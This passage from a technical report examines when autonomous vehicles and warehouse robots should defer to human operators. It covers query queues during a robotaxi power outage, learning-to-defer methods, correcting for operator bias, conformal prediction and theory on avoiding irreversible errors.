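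When reviews took time, the methods that considered the queue generally did much better than those that ignored it, but they had no advantage when experts answered before the next query arrived.

These results do not directly apply to a power cut. The analysis assumes that confidence levels and the correctness of answers follow the same distribution in every round, independently of earlier rounds. A shared cause breaks this assumption because it produces many doubtful cases at once and may lower the accuracy at a given confidence level. A policy learned on ordinary days would then start with the wrong values of h. The analysis also assumes that experts are always right and that the system can only give its own answer or query an expert, with no fallback.

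### Shortening the queue

Based on the formula for the answer time, operators could shorten it by lengthening the time between requests, reducing the number of vehicles that ask, or adding staff. They can also change the order in which requests are answered.

Asking less often shortens the answer time more than any other change of the same size. If each of the 1,000 cars needed confirmation at half as many intersections, it would ask again 6 minutes after its last answer instead of 3. The assistants would receive 2.6 requests a second, fewer than they can handle, and the answer time would fall from 106 s to about 20 s.

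One way to achieve this is to answer a question once for the whole fleet. Waymo's blackout regions do part of this, because a car notified of the outage no longer has to determine whether a signal is dark or just hard to see. In the warehouse, one message that the lamps have changed could replace 20 queries. But a shared answer covers only the conditions the vehicles have in common, not whether an officer is standing in the next intersection or a particular warehouse aisle is clear.

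A shared answer also concentrates the risk of a mistake. If assistants are wrong 2% of the time and answer 1,000 cars separately, about 20 cars get a wrong answer. A shared answer produces the same number of errors on average, but has a 2% chance of misleading all 1,000 cars at once. But a fleet operator can have three people spend five minutes checking one shared answer, which would be impossible for 1,000 separate answers. The shared answer also needs an expiry time, because power returns to different streets at different times.

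Priority by time budget helps the cars for which a delay matters most, without adding work for the assistants. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cars are blocking an intersection or an emergency vehicle, and the assistants always answer these first. These cars get their answers in little more than 20 s, while the answer time for the other 900 rises from 106 s to 120 s. The system has to know which cars are in the way, and a car stuck behind another robotaxi may have to wait until that one moves. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, and argues that treating each car as independent makes such a jam hard to clear.

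Reserve staff are the most direct remedy. The 1,000 cars would need 100 assistants instead of 70, or about 122 if the rest of the fleet kept sending requests at its usual rate. Most of the extra assistants would be idle on ordinary days unless they had other work they could leave quickly. They would also have to start in time. On 20 December, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged, but the first signals had gone dark five hours before the surge, so a company that called in its reserve when the signals failed would have had time. Waymo told the supervisors that it can increase the number of assistants with demand and that the assistants' location had made no difference that evening.

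Withdrawing cars works in the same way. Taking 300 of the 1,000 cars off the road leaves the 700 that the assistants can serve. This too has to happen early, while the cars can still reach a parking place without much help.

The length of the queue matters less when the fallback does not block others. A car that can pull over to the kerb before an intersection and wait there for 106 s delays hardly anyone but its passenger, while a car that stops in the lane delays everyone behind it. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not might belong at level 3 of driving automation, which relies on a person to take over, instead of level 4.

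### Accepting more risk in an emergency

One objection to asking less when the queue is long is that a car asks because it is unsure, and having 300 others waiting does not make it more certain. A power cut may well make its predictions worse, since pedestrians and drivers behave unusually and officers direct traffic by hand. The crash of 8 May took place at an intersection of this kind. No published account links it to the changes Waymo made after the outage, but a car might make this sort of error more often if it crossed more decisively.

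Waiting is also risky, as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late shows. Whether a confirmation is worth the delay depends on how often assistants prevent bad crossings, and Waymo has not published that figure. The company told KQED that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark intersections without incident. Even if the crossings were independent, this record is compatible with a collision rate of up to about one in 2,300 crossings at 95% confidence, and it includes crossings that an assistant had approved. It therefore does not show that the cars would have been safe without the checks.

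The objection is strongest when the only alternative to asking is to trust the prediction, as in the model of Saketos and colleagues. A good fallback reduces the need to take that risk. In the warehouse's quiet aisle, the vehicle followed its prediction if the chance of an error was below 1.6% and otherwise asked. If the queue makes asking pointless, the vehicle chooses between the prediction and the fallback, and the limit rises to 2%. A longer queue doesn't raise it further, because above 2% the fallback is the better choice.

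If a car has already stopped in an intersection, its fallback is to stay there, which may do far more than 20 units of harm when an ambulance is behind it. If staying did 100 units of harm and a collision still did 1,000, the car should go even with a 10% chance of being wrong. Engineers can keep this acceptable chance of error low by making the car decide earlier, while there is still space at the kerb.

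## Policies that learn when to ask

Operators and models are each more accurate on some scenes than on others. A system can learn these differences from past cases that include the model's answer, the operator's answer and the correct answer.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a model together with a rule that assigns each decision to either the model or an expert, whichever is more likely to be right. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), contrasts this approach with human oversight, where a person reviews the model's prediction and may overrule it.

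Let h(x) be the model's answer to input x, m the expert's answer and y the correct one. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard loss as

L(h, r) = average of { (1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y] }

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is the share of cases that the model and the expert together get wrong. The best rule defers when

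P(m = y | x) ≥ max over y of P(y | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the highest accuracy any model could achieve with the same input. An expert can do better by knowing something the input does not contain, for example that a supplier has just changed its packaging.

This differs from asking whenever the model is unsure. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has to decide whether an aisle is clear, and it meets 100 scenes with glare on a wet floor and 100 with a plastic bag on the floor:

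| Scene | Model right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 70% | 60% |
| Plastic bag | 90% | 99% |

A vehicle that asks the operator about the glare, where its model is less certain, gets 60 + 90 = 150 of the 200 scenes right, compared with 160 if it never asked. The operator sees the same washed-out picture as the model, so the model's uncertainty is no reason to expect a better answer from the operator. The best rule asks about the bags instead and gets 70 + 99 = 169 right.

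Engineers cannot train a network on this loss directly, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. Mozannar and Sontag derived a smooth substitute in 2020. It gives the network one extra output, "defer", and uses the loss

−log s(y) − 1[m = y] · log s(defer)

where s is the share that the network assigns to each output, and the shares add up to 1. The first term rewards a high share for the correct answer. The second rewards a high share for deferral, but only in cases the expert got right. At the minimum, each share is proportional to the chance that the answer, or the expert, is right. For the glare, the network gives its own best answer 0.44 and deferral 0.38, so it decides alone. For the bags, the shares are 0.45 and 0.50, so it defers.

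The rule picks the better of two answers even if neither is good enough. In the glare, the better answer is still wrong 30% of the time, while the vehicle's fallback is worth using once the chance of an error exceeds 2%. The basic loss also counts all mistakes equally and adds no penalty for a query. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, add a penalty β for each query, so asking is worthwhile only if the expert's advantage exceeds β. If a mistake adds 1,000 units of loss, the 21 units for a query and an average wait in the busy aisle correspond to a β of 0.021. The operator's advantage with the bags is 0.09, so the vehicle should still ask.

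### Experts whose availability and skill vary

Standard training assumes the same experts are always available. Dang and colleagues drop this assumption and let the system learn while it runs. In each round, it receives an input and a list of available experts, then either answers itself or chooses an expert. It then learns only whether the chosen answer was right, not what the others would have said.

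To keep learning about every option, the system picks one at random with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, capped at one half. Dang and colleagues prove that the expected regret (the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight) grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof allows the inputs and the list of experts to change arbitrarily, but the chance that each answer is correct for a given input and list must stay fixed. It also requires that switching between linear rules from round to round would do no better than using the best single one.

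At 36,000 predictions an hour, the warehouse vehicle would make about 1,600 random choices in its first hour, and 3% of its choices would still be random at the end of that hour. A random choice could be to treat a blocked aisle as clear. The engineers would have to restrict the random choices to harmless ones, such as asking an operator when the vehicle has already stopped, but the theorem does not cover a policy with that restriction.

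The main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed in the other two. The experts' categories and availability changed during the run. The experts that the system consulted were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose. This version updated the weights differently from the one in the proof, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

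### Experts whose reliability drifts

People also get better or worse during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they recognised as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In Mou and colleagues' own system, the deferral rule depends on time. One version has a separate rule for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

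They tested both on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over 50 images. The recurrent version raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

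Most of the gain on the photographs came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.58 points when one expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. The warehouse could therefore start with a simple input, such as how long each operator has been on shift.

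As an expert tires, the system gives more cases to the model. This reduces errors if the model is now more reliable than the expert, but it also removes human oversight, as Mou and colleagues warn. When the only choice is between a tired operator and a doubtful prediction, the vehicle should use its fallback.

### Correcting an answer

An operator who makes a consistent error can still be useful to ask, because the system can correct for it. Suppose the vehicle is standing in an aisle and asks an operator how far ahead the floor is clear. The operator's estimates are 0.5 m too long on average, with a random error of 0.2 m (standard deviation). The vehicle's own estimate has no bias but a random error of 0.4 m. The mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 m² for the operator and 0.4² = 0.16 m² for the vehicle. If the vehicle subtracts 0.5 m from each answer, the operator's mean squared error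 falls to 0.2² = 0.04 m², a quarter of the vehicle's.

The correction can change the vehicle's speed limit. If the operator answers 2.5 m, the agreement rule from the section on detection allows the full speed of 2 m/s, but the corrected value of 2.0 m limits the vehicle to 1.84 m/s.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, build this into deferral. The final prediction is

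Ŷ = M + Δ(M − h)

where M is the expert's answer, h the system's own prediction and Δ a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The system chooses Δ before it sees the answer. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias and also adjust large disagreements more than small ones.

The system has to decide whether an answer is worth its fee while it is still learning the correction. Early corrections are poor, so the expert looks less useful than it will later be. If the system stops asking, it gets no new data to improve the correction. The algorithm counters this with a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1). They assume that fixed models of a given form describe the best correction and the remaining error, that the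 true value becomes known after every round, and that buying an answer does not affect the outcome.

On one synthetic data stream and weather records from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi, errors and fees totaled 2% to 7% less than with the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. When the query fee on the Jena data rose fiftyfold, queries fell from 96% of rounds to 0.1%.

The experts in these tests were forecasting programs or simulated sensors. A person's bias may be less stable, especially if operators find out that the vehicle subtracts half a metre from their estimates and start adding it. Squared error also penalises overestimates and underestimates of distance equally. If a careful operator always reports half a metre less than the true distance, the system learns to add it back, which removes a safety margin the operator left on purpose.

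### "Fail Fast, or Ask"

Sometimes a model takes so long that the system should ask a person before the model has finished. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, studied this on 500 difficult mathematics problems using reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The outlier score was the length of the model's written reasoning, which tends to be longer when the model is about to make a mistake.

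When the 7.5% of problems with the longest reasoning went to a person, Qwen3's error rate on the remaining problems fell from 2.8% to under 1%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when up to 20% of the problems went to a person. The method did not improve results for OpenAI's o3.

These models took 68 to 126 s per problem on average, so the researchers put a faster model, Llama 3.1, in front of them. Llama 3.1 took 12.4 s and either answered the problem, passed it to the reasoning model or sent it to the person. When it handled 60% of the problems without the reasoning model, the system with DeepSeek R1 was 36.5% faster and 45.8% cheaper. The paper's abstract rounds these figures up to 40% and 50%. Accuracy on the answered problems, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 96% to 91%.

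The fast model handled half the problems, so the average time should have been 12.4 + 0.5 × 89.7 = 57 s, 36% less than with DeepSeek R1 alone. The measured saving was only 26%, because the fast model keeps the easy problems and those it passes on take the reasoning model longer than average. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag.

Their calculation assumes that the person answers instantly and perfectly. If the person takes five minutes and receives 10% of the problems, the average time rises by 30 s with or without the fast model, and the time saving shrinks from 36.5% to 27%. Mistakes matter more than delays, because the whole system would make more errors than Qwen3 alone if the person got over a quarter of Qwen3's deferred problems wrong. This could happen, since people may find the same problems hard. Zellinger and Thomson recommend choosing experts by their accuracy on the problems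 that are difficult for the model.

### Which methods model time

Of the methods for deferral in this report, only the one for congested experts in the previous section lets a person's answer take time:

| Work | How time enters | When the expert's answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Position of the case in a session | At once |
| Dang and colleagues | Number of the round, changing availability | In the same round |
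| Montreuil and colleagues | Number of the round | In the same round |
| Zellinger and Thomson | Seconds of computing time | At once |
| Saketos and colleagues | Rounds spent in a queue | After a random number of rounds |

The delay Mou and colleagues tested was in the feedback on whether the expert had been right. Delivering that feedback only every ten cases lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Dang and colleagues also mention 2024 work by Lykouris and Weng in which human reviews take longer when the system requests more of them.

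A fixed penalty per query can represent the average wait for an answer, but not a deadline. A policy trained with immediate answers would be just as likely to send the plastic-bag query with 1.1 s left before the vehicle must brake as when the vehicle is standing still. Engineers can still use such a policy after the vehicle has stopped, when waiting only causes a delay.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

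Conformal prediction can put an interval around a number, as described in the section on detection, and it can also produce a list of plausible actions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses it this way in KnowNo, a framework for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model helps to plan the robot's actions, and conformal prediction narrows the options to the plausible ones. The robot carries out the action if only one is left and asks a person if there are several.

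For the warehouse vehicle, a simple version might work like this:

1. The engineers collect 99 scenes and record the right action for each: drive on, creep past, wait or take a detour.
2. For each scene, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
3. They sort these scores and take the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. In a new scene, the vehicle keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

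If the model gives "drive on" 0.90 and no other action more than 0.05, only "drive on" is listed and the vehicle drives on. If it gives "drive on" 0.48 and "creep past" 0.35, both are listed and the vehicle asks a person to choose. The list includes the right action in at least 95% of scenes, provided the new scene is exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the person always picks the right action when it is listed, the vehicle also acts correctly at least 95% of the time. A poorer model produces longer lists and therefore more questions.

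The other 5% can include confident mistakes, such as scoring "drive on" at 0.97 in front of a film-wrapped pallet. The list then has only one entry, so the system doesn't ask a human. If each trip involved 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% miss rate, 64% of trips would contain at least one miss. Engineers can limit the risk per trip by calibrating on whole trips and using the worst score from each, but this makes the lists longer.

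A late answer breaks the guarantee about what the vehicle finally does, although it does not change the chance that the right action was on the list when the vehicle asked. If the scene has changed since then, the right action may no longer be on the list. If the vehicle times out and takes the most likely action on the list, it loses the human choice on which the guarantee relied. The vehicle therefore needs a hold action that keeps the scene safe and as unchanged as possible, and it should compute a new list before it moves.

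*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the use of conformal prediction to teams of robots, whose questions could also form a queue.

### Asking to avoid irreversible errors

A system can't make up for some mistakes later, such as a collision, but most theories of learning assume that it can. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a system that must not learn by trial and error in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the system sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action for it. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The aim is to do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

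Their first result is that, without further restrictions on the mentor's behaviour, any system that asks in a vanishing share of steps can face a situation in which catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would always avoid it. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only 1,000 queries. In at least 9,000 sections the system has to guess, and half its guesses are wrong. Even if each wrong guess has only a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the system has about a one in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

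The positive result restricts the mentor to a known class of policies that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm combines two precautions:

- It gives every candidate policy a weight, queries the mentor at random in a small share of steps, and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. This limits the number of mistakes.
- Before acting on a policy's proposal, it looks for the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is too far away, it asks. This limits the harm from each mistake.

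The second precaution relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the system copies the mentor's action from a similar input, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L.

For inputs with n dimensions, the added chance of catastrophe over a run of T steps is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T. If the inputs stay within a bounded range, the number of queries grows at most as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Both the total harm and the share of steps with a query therefore approach zero, but they may do so extremely slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper limit on the share of steps with a query after a million steps is 10% with one dimension and 72% with ten. With ten dimensions, it falls to 1% only after 10⁸⁴ steps.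 A real system might ask far less often, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to systems that must also do their job well. In this setting, an action can permanently change which situations come next, and nobody resets the system. Without help, the task is hopeless, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting failure, and the system can only find out by trying it. With a mentor and local generalization, the system's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The comparison is strict because the mentor starts from the same initial state and follows a separate course, so a vehicle that wrecks itself is not judged only on what it could still do after the wreck.

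Neither guarantee holds as stated if the answer is delayed. Plaut and colleagues specify that the system sees the mentor's answer before it acts. The standard theory allows the system to see the answer afterwards, but only because it assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. A safe hold action can restore the argument, because engineers can treat the whole wait as one step if the vehicle is stationary, nothing can go wrong while it waits, and the scene does not change. At full speed with 1.1 s left, none of these conditions holds.

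Both guarantees are also relative to the mentor's performance. If the operator would direct the vehicle into a school bus's stop arm, a system that has learned to match the operator will drive into it. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding high-stakes applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Too few outliers to learn from

A deferral rule gets the least training on outliers, the cases where it matters most. If one prediction in 100,000 is a true outlier, a rule that mishandles every outlier raises the average loss by only 0.001 percentage points. Training will do little to correct such a small loss, and a slight improvement on more common inputs, such as plastic bags, will outweigh it. Engineers can give outliers a thousand times the weight, but the rule may then overfit to the few examples they have.

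Showing that an operator's error rate is at most 1% takes 300 correct answers. With one new case every 83 hours, one vehicle would need 2.8 years of continuous driving to collect them, and 20 vehicles would need 52 days. If there are ten kinds of outlier and the operators are better at some than at others, each kind needs its own 300 answers.

The policy's choices can make the shortage worse. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. The warehouse could gather feedback without risk by showing operators recorded scenes in quiet hours. It could also stage awkward cases with soft obstacles. But recorded scenes put operators under less pressure than live ones, and staged cases include only the hazards that somebody has thought of.

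When an input is far from its training data, a learned rule still returns a confident choice between model and operator, whereas the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues triggers a query because there is no similar case. Engineers could therefore use the learned rule only where it has enough similar past cases, and elsewhere have the vehicle brake first and then query the operator. The vehicle would still miss a pallet whose features match those of an empty aisle.
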